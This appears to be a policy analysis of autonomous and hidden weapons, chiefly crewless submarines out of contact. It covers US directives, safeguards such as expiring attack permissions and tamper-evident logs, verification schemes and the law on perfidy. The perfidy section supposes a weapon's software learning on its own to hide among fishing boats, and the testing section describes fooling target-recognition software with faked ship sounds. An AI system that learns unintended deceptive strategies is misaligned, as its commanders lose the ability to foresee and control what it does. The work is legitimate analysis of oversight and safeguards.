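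A homing torpedo passes this test fairly easily. If it runs for ten minutes at 40 knots and ships travel at 15 knots, it can meet only ships that were within about 9 nautical miles of the launch point when it was fired. That area is roughly 260 square nautical miles, compared with about 200,000 for the submarine that is silent for 12 hours. A captain can check most of the smaller area before firing. The torpedo may still home in on the wrong ship, but the captain can foresee that risk and wait if a ferry is close to the target.

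A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, is a harder case. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without further human involvement. At launch, a commander may know that every radar in the area is military and in open country. But a truck travelling at 50 km/h could carry a radar into a town 25 km away in half an hour, and the Harpy has limited ability to detect what is nearby. Control before launch seems defensible if the commander restricts the search to a small, empty area and a short period, but much less so for a nine-hour search over a populated region.

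An armed patrol lasting weeks strains foresight far more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of some event that would make an attack wrong, such as a ceasefire or a change in a ferry route. The chance that at least one such event has occurred after t days is

1 − 0.99^t

The probability is about 1 in 14,000 for the ten-minute torpedo, 1 in 270 for the nine-hour munition, and 60% for a 90-day patrol. Contact every 12 hours would limit the time the vehicle acted on outdated orders to 12 hours at most, provided that headquarters had heard about the change, but it would not make these events rarer.

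Broad target classes add a separate risk. Suppose the software mistakes one merchant ship in every 1,000 for a warship, and mistakes are independent. If two merchant ships are near the torpedo's target, the chance of a mistake is about 0.2%. If the patrolling submarine comes within range of 2,000 merchant ships, the chance of at least one mistake is about 86%. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the patrol's commander should expect it to misidentify at least one merchant ship.

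The figures are invented, but they show why the torpedo is not a sufficient precedent for the patrol. Horowitz and Scharre's standard leads to a similar conclusion, since a commander who cannot know what shipping the vehicle will meet next month may lack enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful. A navy could make the submarine's encounters easier to predict by sending it after one ship that an operator had already chosen, or by letting it fire only for a short time in waters the navy knew to be empty. The patrol would then resemble a long torpedo run and lose much of the military appeal of a submarine that can roam in search of targets.

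At least one air force has found that control before launch was not enough, even for a missile. An early version of Britain's Brimstone could only search for targets by itself, inside an area that an operator had marked out. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser. The objection concerned one campaign, so it does not show that the original missile would have been unacceptable everywhere. But the original missile had two limits that a patrolling submarine lacks. It could not loiter, and its operator had to believe that there were targets in the area before firing.

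### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with what she calls meaningful human certification, which people would give in advance. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate and specify the conditions for attacking it. Engineers and military buyers would certify that the weapon could identify and engage that kind of target better than a human could in similar circumstances, and that it had safeguards against hacking. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

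Cummings uses the Tomahawk cruise missile as her model. It can hit a fixed, well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, more accurately than a pilot could, and people choose the building before launch. Such targeting can still fail, as it did in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bomb hit the location it was sent to, but planners had relied on faulty maps and supplied the wrong coordinates. Cummings acknowledges the failure but says the line of accountability was clear.

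Few military targets are as fixed as a building, and in 2019 Cummings did not think that weapons relying on machine learning could yet pass her test for moving targets. She gave the example of image-recognition software that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side. Error rates from that time are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting obstacle is that engineers did not know how to predict when such software would fail, and Cummings described certifying it as an unsolved problem for both civilian and military machines.

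To be 95% confident that software misidentifies fewer than one merchant ship in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the ships, weather and enemy deception that the weapon would meet at sea. Even then, a submarine with a true error rate just under that limit would probably misidentify at least one of the 2,000 merchant ships on its patrol.

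Certification is a good reason to trust a weapon's ability to recognise targets, but someone still has to judge whether a particular attack is right. A submarine might recognise warships better than any human and still sink one an hour after a ceasefire. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a machine that makes fewer mistakes overall may still make some that a person would easily have avoided. The proposal assigns the judgement about each attack to the person who chose the target and the conditions, so it works best against targets that are unlikely to change, where control before launch already works.

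### Opaque software out of range

Software that nobody fully understands makes it harder to rely on instructions given before launch. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could in theory understand it but lack the skill or time, for instance because engineers retrain it every few weeks. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, perhaps because it rewrites its own program while operating. They argue that large machine-learning systems are usually opaque in both ways.

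If such a system identifies an unarmed person as a threat, a human who has to decide what happens next can look at the video and see the mistake. But when the same software controls an autonomous weapon that is out of its operators' communication range, there may be nobody who can stop the attack. Limits set before launch may not help either, because users cannot write rules to prevent mistakes they do not know the software can make.

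This directly challenges the case for control before launch, which assumes that trained operators know a weapon's limitations. A torpedo crew may know that a noisy decoy can attract its weapon and plan around that. If the weapon runs on opaque software, the crew may know how often it fails in tests but not what makes it fail.

Wood and Rebera nevertheless think that people can use some opaque systems responsibly. In their view, this depends on the character and practical judgement of whoever deploys the system, and on that person having a minimum knowledge of how it works. A good commander notices things that no rulebook lists. For example, software might correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss the reasons for sparing them. Wood and Rebera therefore want armed forces to train people's judgement as well as seek technical solutions, such as software that explains its outputs.

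With a hidden weapon, commanders have to exercise all of that judgement before they lose contact. Deciding not to send an opaque weapon into busy waters can be a real form of control. But judgement usually improves with feedback, and commanders get less feedback from a weapon they cannot contact. If an attack leaves no survivors and the vehicle never returns, the commander may not find out that the decision to send it was bad.

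### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" in its glossary or use the phrase "meaningful human control". The wording allows commanders and operators to exercise their judgement before launch and does not require a person to approve each attack.

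The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. By then Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the case for control before launch, was the official responsible for the subject at the Pentagon. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was not a major policy change, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

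The directive requires senior review instead of setting prohibitions. Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before the armed forces can use it operationally, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, the weapon's testing, its legal review and whether it allows appropriate human judgement. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

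Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator selects their targets. Certain operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed crewless vehicles by attacking objects, not people. The exemption also covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects.

A submarine that chose which enemy ships to sink while out of contact would need both reviews, unless it received a waiver. Under both the directive and the CCW chair's reading, an operator who enters only a type of ship has not selected the targets. Even if the submarine fired only to protect itself, it could not use the exemption for defending crewless vehicles. That exemption covers weapons whose operators can intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage, and nobody could intervene while the submarine was out of contact.

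The 2023 text has no rule specifically about lost communications. The closest rule applies when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. The weapon must then "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". An out-of-contact submarine could not obtain this input, so it would have to stop. But the rule would let it keep attacking without contact as long as it stayed within its limits.

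The rule covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including those that do not need senior review. Like the rest of the directive, it does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers manually. The exclusion of mines matters for hidden weapons because a new weapon like CAPTOR, which selected its own targets, would fall outside the directive if the Pentagon classed it as a mine. It is less clear how the Pentagon would class a vehicle that travels underwater to a position, settles on the seabed and waits there with torpedoes.

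The 2012 edition explicitly covered lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms. If the link degraded or failed, they had to limit attacks to targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 definitions have much the same effect. A weapon that began choosing targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied. Neither edition required every autonomous weapon to stop attacking when it lost contact.

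The Department of Defense also treats degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, and tells designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But its directive defines a failure as a loss of intended function, and a submarine that stays silent on purpose is working as intended. The safeguard therefore doesn't seem to cover planned silence, although it would cover jamming by an enemy.

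### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI by removing unnecessary barriers, while keeping commanders accountable and AI systems reliable and controllable.

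It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A silent submarine would not meet the monitoring requirement. If the new directive applied this definition to every moment of a mission, it would be stricter than the 2023 text. If periodic contact counted as monitoring, little would change for hidden vehicles.

The order followed a dispute about who may limit the military's use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's February and March measures against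 the company as unprecedented and coercive. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth a week after the order that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgement. In his letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he wrote that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians so that allies would withdraw access to their bases. He asked how the new text would prevent this, and whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. The new text did not yet exist, so the letter is evidence only of what critics feared.

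A separate change in military doctrine suggests that the Pentagon expects human involvement to shrink. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, officials revised the armed forces' targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements could both be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing the present.

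Other proposals concern the directive's definitions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definitions should cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or missile that attacks. This would help with hidden weapons whose targeting software runs on another machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories, because people often confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it can still attack them after losing contact. An operator-supervised weapon may choose its own targets, so the operator can supervise it only while they are in contact.

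Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July 2026. The department may have issued a new directive by the September deadline or in the month after it, but this is unconfirmed, so the 2023 rules may no longer be in force. A public text might not contain all the rules, because the White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

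## Which safeguards still work out of contact, and can outsiders verify them?

While a weapon is out of contact, the only safeguards that work are the ones people arranged beforehand. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts safeguards into controls on the weapon itself, on the environment in which it operates, and on how people and the machine interact. The study was a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. All three types of control address the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

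### What survives when contact is lost

Limits on the weapon hold up best when contact is lost. Before launch, operators can restrict what it may attack, where and for how long, and how many munitions it carries, and they can give it a list of places it must never strike. These limits stay in force without further communication, but they cannot reflect what operators learn later. Boulanin and colleagues add that a target profile is based on technical features such as heat, speed or radio emissions, while legal protection depends on what people are doing and can change quickly. A warship whose crew is surrendering may sound the same on sonar as one preparing to fire.

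Control over the environment works only partly when a weapon is out of contact. A state can fence off land or declare an exclusion zone at sea, as armed forces already do around some mines and air defences. The zone keeps protecting civilians while the weapon is out of contact if somebody else patrols it. However, the enemy learns from a public warning roughly where to look for a hidden weapon. A navy could make the enemy search 20 times as much sea by declaring a zone 20 times as large as the area its submarine patrols, but civilian ships would have to avoid all of it. A navy that wants to keep the whole operation secret cannot issue a warning.

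Controls that depend on people interacting with the machine mostly fail when it is out of contact. Nobody can veto an attack or take over the weapon, which leaves the operators' training and what they do when contact resumes. Boulanin and colleagues quote a description of work with the Patriot air defence system as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The operators of a silent submarine could face something similar when it reports.

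They would also need enough colleagues. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for safe staffing:

N = V + P + 1

The formula V + P + 1 gives the number of people needed, where V is the number of vehicles, P is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Ten submarines with one payload each would need 21 people. A navy might want to assign fewer because the vehicles are out of contact most of the time, but operators have the most to catch up on after a long silence.

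When one kind of control fails, Boulanin and colleagues want the others to become stricter. They think a weapon that attacks objects might need no human supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make its effects certain enough. They expect weapons that attack people to always need close human involvement. This would rule out a machine that hunts soldiers while out of contact, but might allow one that sinks ships in an otherwise empty area. The distinction between objects and people is harder to apply at sea, because warships carry crews.

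### Limits on area, time and targets

Limits on area and time prevent a weapon from straying into busy waters or continuing to fight after its mission has ended. They also reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. If tighter limits cut the number of merchant ships in the earlier example from 2,000 to 100, the chance of at least one mistake would fall from 86% to about 10%. The military disadvantage is that the weapon can't attack an enemy outside the limits, and the enemy may work out where those limits are.

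An underwater vehicle may also have trouble staying inside its area without satellite navigation. Suppose its estimate of its own position could drift by one nautical mile a day. After 30 days without a correction, it could be 30 miles from its estimated position. To be sure it stayed within 50 miles of a point, operators would have to program a limit of 20 miles, which would leave only 16% of the area. The vehicle could instead raise an antenna to correct its position, at some risk of revealing itself.

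Narrowing the target type helps prevent strikes on kinds of ship the operators never meant to attack. A submarine allowed to attack only one class of warship, with a distinctive sound, is less likely to sink a freighter than one allowed to attack anything resembling a warship. But it will let other lawful targets pass, and an enemy who learns which class it targets can try to change how those ships sound.

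### Permission to attack that expires

A vehicle that doesn't receive a recall order keeps attacking. It is safer to give the vehicle permission to attack that expires unless headquarters renews it. If a ceasefire begins, headquarters stops sending renewals, and the vehicle disarms itself when its permission expires, even if it can't be reached.

The renewal can be a short broadcast, so the vehicle doesn't have to transmit. It needs a code that the enemy can't forge, and a date so that the enemy can't reuse a recording of an old renewal. But a vehicle that misses its renewals has no military use until it receives one.

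The length of the permission determines how often that happens. Suppose headquarters broadcasts once a day and each broadcast has a 90% chance of reaching the vehicle. If permission lasts one day, the vehicle will be disarmed on 10% of days. If permission lasts three days, the vehicle will be disarmed only after missing three broadcasts in a row, which happens 0.1% of the time if the misses are independent. But it might then keep attacking for up to three days after a ceasefire. An enemy can also disarm it by jamming every broadcast for three days.

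*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related safeguard for AI systems, including autonomous weapons. Software would check a system's legal authority whenever the system acts, and the people responsible for the system could revoke that authority. This would make it clearer who had authorised an attack. But a revocation, like a recall order, has to reach the machine, so a hidden weapon that is out of contact would still need permission that expires automatically.

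Permission can also depend on the stage of the mission. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching. A submarine could cross an ocean in silence with its torpedoes locked, and unlock them only after headquarters confirmed that the war was still going on and the area was still clear.

### Aborting when contact fails

A weapon with an abort default stops attacking whenever its link fails, so it cannot choose targets after people have lost the ability to stop it. However, an enemy could end the mission just by jamming the link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons can, in theory, keep operating where the signal is lost, an advantage that an abort default gives up.

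Jamming is less of a problem for a weapon that is hard to find. An enemy who doesn't know where the weapon is has to jam a wide area, perhaps for weeks, and a jammer is easy to locate because it transmits. Jamming would be a bigger problem for attack drones over a front line, because the enemy knows roughly where they will fly.

A rule to abort whenever the link is lost makes no sense for a submarine on a planned silent patrol, because the link is down nearly all the time. The navy could instead tell the submarine to abort only if it misses a scheduled broadcast, which amounts to permission that expires. It could also choose a milder default, such as letting the submarine finish an attack on a ship that an operator had already selected but start no new ones, or having it stop attacking and continue to watch. The navy would then lose only part of the mission to jamming.

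### Self-disabling

A weapon that disables itself can't remain dangerous for years after its owner loses it. Boulanin and colleagues write that a weapon could stop, destroy itself or return to a set place if it malfunctions, leaves its permitted area or runs past its permitted time. Treaty rules already require some landmines to deactivate themselves.

Each response has drawbacks. An enemy may salvage a vehicle that goes inert on the seabed and study its software. An explosion would prevent that, but it might reveal the operation or hurt somebody nearby, and it would destroy any record on board. A vehicle that heads home may lead an enemy to its base, and a damaged one may not get there. The mechanism can also fail. If it worked 99% of the time and a navy lost 500 armed vehicles, about five of them would stay armed.

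### Testing against deception

Realistic testing can expose software that is easy to fool, which matters more for a weapon out of contact because nobody can notice the trick and intervene. Soldiers were already fooling sensors during the Vietnam War. Communist forces hung bags of urine near American devices that detected people by smell and played recordings of vehicles next to hidden microphones, leading American aircraft to bomb empty jungle.

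To test a submarine's software properly, a navy would need a team to try to deceive it. The team might broadcast a warship's sound from a freighter, or alter a warship's engines so that it sounded like a ferry. If testers had to repeat the 3,000 or so faultless trials in the earlier example for each of ten deceptions, they would need about 30,000. Simulation would make that many trials practical, but only for deceptions the testers had thought of.

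Trials at sea also give rival navies a chance to record the vehicle's sound and see what deceives it. The results go out of date as rivals adapt and engineers change the software, so the navy has to repeat the trials or accept more risk.

### Records that reveal tampering

Even if these safeguards fail, a record of the silent period could let others work out what happened, provided that the weapon's owner can't secretly rewrite it. Engineers make records tamper-evident with a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short code, or digest. Changing one character of the data gives a different digest, and nobody can feasibly find other data that produces the same one. The vehicle's computer would build the record in steps:

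1. It writes the first entry, such as "launched with software version 4", and calculates the digest of that entry.
2. It writes the second entry, such as "contact classified as merchant ship", and calculates a digest of this entry and the previous digest together.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so each digest depends on everything before it.

If e stands for an entry, d for a digest, j for the entry's number and H for the hash function, then

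d(j) = H(j, e(j), d(j − 1))

Suppose the third entry is "fired torpedo", and the navy wants to change "merchant ship" to "warship" in the second. That alters the second digest and therefore every later one, but the navy could recalculate them all and produce a consistent false record. The change would show only if somebody outside the navy held the original last digest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which deals with records of what AI agents do, makes a similar criticism of Amazon's cloud logs. Users have to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute, as a navy would be if it were accused of sinking a ferry.

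The outsider also needs to know how many entries the record had. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity software, explains that the beginning of a valid record is itself a valid record. If the navy cut off the end, the outsider might notice only that the record was short.

If the computer mixes a secret key into each digest, replaces the key after every entry and erases the old one, an enemy who captures the vehicle can't convincingly rewrite earlier entries. The owner still could if it had kept a copy of the first key.

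A silent machine cannot deposit its latest digest with anyone until contact resumes. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on software agents, states that its method does not guarantee any protection against someone deleting entries made since the last checkpoint. The software in that paper creates a checkpoint in every cycle of its work, so few entries are at risk. A submarine that is silent for 12 hours would leave 12 hours of entries exposed, possibly including the record of an attack.

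A 256-bit digest and a 32-bit entry count would cover the whole record up to that point and take less than a third of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. But the submarine would have to reveal itself to send them. If its owner received the record first, the owner could rewrite it before passing on a digest, so the message would have to come from a sealed device that the owner couldn't alter.

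If a vehicle is lost, its record may be lost too. Headquarters can partly make up for this by depositing digests of the orders, the target list and the software before launch. The navy could then still prove which instructions it had given, though not what the vehicle did.

Even a complete record whose last digest was safely deposited proves only that nobody changed it after the deposit. If the software mistook a ferry for a warship, the record will contain that mistake, and reviewers will need the original sound recording to detect it. The record can't reveal events that the computer failed to log, or an attack by a different weapon that kept no record. It may show that somebody pressed a button to approve an attack, but not whether that person thought about the decision.

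### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Governments have usually verified arms control agreements by counting or measuring physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

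Autonomy has no such signature. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that almost any weapon could have autonomous functions and that nobody can tell from outside how much it depends on a person. Parts of the system may also be far apart, so it can be unclear where the weapon begins and ends. Satellites can count submarines at a dock, but the same submarine could be under remote control on one patrol and choose its own targets on the next. Small vehicles and those already at sea are hard even to count.

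Inspecting the software would be of limited use. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks that armed forces would reject such inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers have no method of examining AI systems that produces results experts everywhere would accept. Such a method would still not prevent later changes to the software.

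A 2021 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the narrower question of whether a machine contains AI and which functions that AI could command. Checking this could help with a vehicle whose navigation computer has no physical connection to its weapons, but it is less useful when the same computer legitimately handles both. The report noted that few people had proposed practical ways to verify limits on AI.

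### Sealed records of each attack

Instead of trying to prove in advance that a weapon can't act autonomously, inspectors could check afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed this as part of a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but permit most remotely controlled ones. It would work as follows:

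1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, calculates a digest of it and notes the time of the command to attack.
3. The console sends the digest and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also notes when the weapon fires and calculates a digest of the weapon's own data.
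4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the digests and times, and check that the boxes work.
5. If somebody later suspects an autonomous attack, the body asks the state for the full record and compares its digest with the one it already holds.

The command has to come before the shot, and the weapon's box has to contain the console's digest. Together these would be evidence that the weapon was in contact with a human operator when it attacked. Altmann later suggested that the international body could also choose attacks to check at random. It would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, probably no more than about a year. Grounds for suspicion might include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could handle.

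The scheme depends on contact, which a silent weapon lacks. An armed submarine that chose its own target would have no matching command in its box. Gubrud and Altmann want that result, since their treaty would ban such a weapon. But if states permitted control before launch, the scheme would need a different test. Inspectors might compare the attack with sealed orders from before the patrol. They could check whether the submarine had stayed within its area and target list, but not whether a person would have approved that shot.

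Weapons that destroy themselves when they attack also need a different procedure for preserving their records. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before impact, which again requires a communications link. If a submarine disappears, its owner can claim that the record went down with it. A treaty could treat every missing record as a violation, but this would also punish a state whose vehicle sank in a storm.

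### Secrecy and forgery

Armed forces may object that the records would reveal their tactics and equipment. Gubrud and Altmann reply that only digests would leave the state's control until an investigation began, and that a thief who stole the database would find "only strings of gibberish". This is true of the digests, but the database would also contain the time of each attack. A matching time could be enough to expose a government that had denied an attack. States could hide the real entries among dummy ones, but inspectors would then need a way to tell them apart.

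A state might also worry that answering questions about one attack would reveal the whole patrol. A tree of digests could help. The computer pairs up the digests of all the entries, calculates a digest of each pair, and repeats this until a single digest remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a record of about a million, the state would need to hand over only that entry and 20 digests. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes this kind of structure as an established part of secure logging.

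Forgery is harder to rule out than later tampering, because a digest can show that nobody changed a record after it was made, but not that the record was true. A state could let software choose the target while an officer sat at a console and pressed the right buttons. It could also keep some weapons off the register, or build one that fired without triggering its glass box. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They propose combining the records with inspections and national intelligence to make cheating risky. They also expect that a state would need large-scale testing before autonomous weapons were militarily useful, and that this testing would be hard to conceal.

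That last argument is weaker for a hidden weapon, because a navy can test a few vehicles underwater, far from observers, and can test the targeting software on computers ashore. In 2024 Altmann still described the scheme as a concept that needed development and testing, and wrote that researchers had yet to study cheating systematically. The scheme seems a reasonable way for a cooperative state to show that people controlled its attacks, but it offers much less protection against a state determined to deceive.

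### Regulating practice instead of counting weapons

If outsiders can't see whether a weapon is autonomous, a treaty that defines a class of autonomous weapons and limits their number will be very hard to verify. Sauer argues that states should instead regulate what people do. States would accept a duty to keep human control over the use of force, whatever hardware they owned. They would then compare how they control specific weapons in specific situations, and use those comparisons to set minimum standards that vary with the weapon, its surroundings and the length of the mission.

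Sauer's approach avoids a long argument over definitions, and it suits weapons whose autonomy can change with a software update. For a hidden submarine, the standards might cover the longest permitted silence, the kinds of target and what happens when a renewal fails to arrive. But practice is at least as hard to observe as software, especially underwater. The approach gives states something sensible to promise, but they would still need sealed records or a similar method to show they had kept the promise.

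States sometimes accept weapons bans that don't provide for verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no such provisions, yet states regularly respect them. The treaty banning biological weapons also lacks formal verification, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have notoriously violated it. The ban on chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections when one state suspects another of a violation, but no state had ever used them.

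AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, recommends that willing states write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as others did in the Oslo process that banned cluster munitions. It argues that, because of the resulting norm, using cluster munitions damaged a state's reputation. Unexploded bomblets are visible evidence of who might have broken the norm. An autonomous attack may leave nothing to distinguish it from a remotely controlled one, so breaking a norm against autonomous weapons would probably damage a state's reputation less.

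### Recent work on verifying military AI

Research on verifying AI agreements grew in 2025, but much of it is not about autonomous weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, covers the most capable general-purpose models and leaves weapons to other researchers. Monitoring computing power is promising for such models because developers need a great deal of it. But a submarine could run its targeting software on a computer that fits inside the hull, so monitoring data centres would reveal little about that software.

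*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the ideal verification method would let one state prove its compliance to another while both keep their most important secrets. Sealed digests are meant to do this for individual attacks. But with a hidden weapon, the secret may be that it exists or where it was, and proof of how it attacked would tend to reveal both.

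Fujimoto and Benz doubt that it is time for full arms control of military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reduce risk without agreeing to numerical limits. Altmann thinks sealed records could be one such measure before any treaty exists, if states trusted an intermediary to hold the digests. The wider climate for arms control is poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. AMC Insights observes that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it.

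Countries that buy weapons could demand proof sooner. The Future Society describes a policy brief by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah on AI-enabled weapons in Africa, where governments rely on suppliers' claims about how a system identifies targets and whether its safeguards stay active. Gor and Yeboah want buyers to write enforceable conditions into their contracts and build regional centres that can test compliance. A buyer could refuse to pay for a drone until testers had cut its communications link, fed it false signals and confirmed that it stopped attacking. The contract would also have to cover software updates, which could change that behaviour after the test.

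## What does international law say about hidden and autonomous weapons?

International law has no general ban on weapons that are hard to detect, and no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. But older rules restrict how a state may disguise a weapon, and sometimes require a ship or aircraft to show who owns it. Mine law also bans anti-personnel landmines that ordinary mine detectors cannot find, and limits how long some hidden weapons can stay dangerous after the people who placed them have left.

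International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). These duties fall on people, so if a crewless submarine will choose its own targets while out of contact, its commander has to judge before launch whether its attacks will comply.

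### Camouflage and perfidy

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses of war. These ruses mislead an enemy about military facts, such as a force's location or size. Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection.

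Giving a submarine quiet machinery and a dark hull is a lawful ruse, because sailors who fail to detect it have not relied on any legal protection. Using a drone marked with a red cross to kill soldiers would be perfidy, because the soldiers would have held their fire out of respect for the law. If such tricks became common, soldiers would start shooting at real medical aircraft.

Warships have more freedom to disguise themselves than aircraft do. By long custom, a warship may fly a false flag as long as it shows its true one before attacking. In November 1941 the German raider *Kormoran*, posing as a Dutch merchant ship, let the Australian cruiser *Sydney* come close. The raider's survivors said it raised the German flag before opening fire, but nobody from *Sydney* survived to confirm this. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding 1994 restatement of the law by naval officers and lawyers, keeps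 the custom but bars warships from ever posing as hospital ships or passenger ships carrying civilians. It bars military aircraft from ever posing as civilian.

Nobody has settled how these rules apply to disguises made of signals that only sensors pick up. Suppose a crewless submarine played a recording of a fishing boat's engine to get past enemy microphones. If the recording is treated like a false flag, the submarine would have to switch it off before firing. A crewless aircraft that transmitted an airliner's identification code would break the stricter rule for aircraft as soon as it began transmitting.

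Autonomy makes perfidy harder to prove, because Article 37 requires an intent to betray the enemy's trust, and software has no intentions in the legal sense. An engineer who programs a vehicle to imitate a hospital ship clearly has that intent. But a vehicle's software might learn in training to stay among fishing boats because it is destroyed less often there, even if nobody programmed it to hide. Investigators would then have to determine whether its commanders knew about this behavior and deployed it anyway.

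### Ukraine's lorry-launched drones

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones, by its own count. It had hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which drove close to the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed.

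Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over a communications link. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and switched to software that followed a planned route to a designated target. If so, people had chosen the targets and the drones were not fully autonomous weapons. The attack is still a useful test of the law on disguise, because the lorries would have been the same if the drones had chosen the aircraft themselves.

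There is a good argument that the disguise was a ruse. Article 37 covers killing, injuring and capturing people, and the drones were sent to destroy aircraft. Russia's defence ministry reported no casualties. The lorries carried the weapons to the area but did not attack anything, and the drones were undisguised when they struck. On this reading, a cabin with a false roof is camouflage, like a gun hidden in a haystack.

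The argument that the attack was perfidious rests on how the lorries got so close. Russian guards may not attack an ordinary civilian lorry, and the plan depended on the guards mistaking these lorries for ordinary ones. Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy, and a lorry full of weapons on a public road arguably feigns that status. Aircraft also have crews and mechanics, so an attack on a working air base could easily have killed someone.

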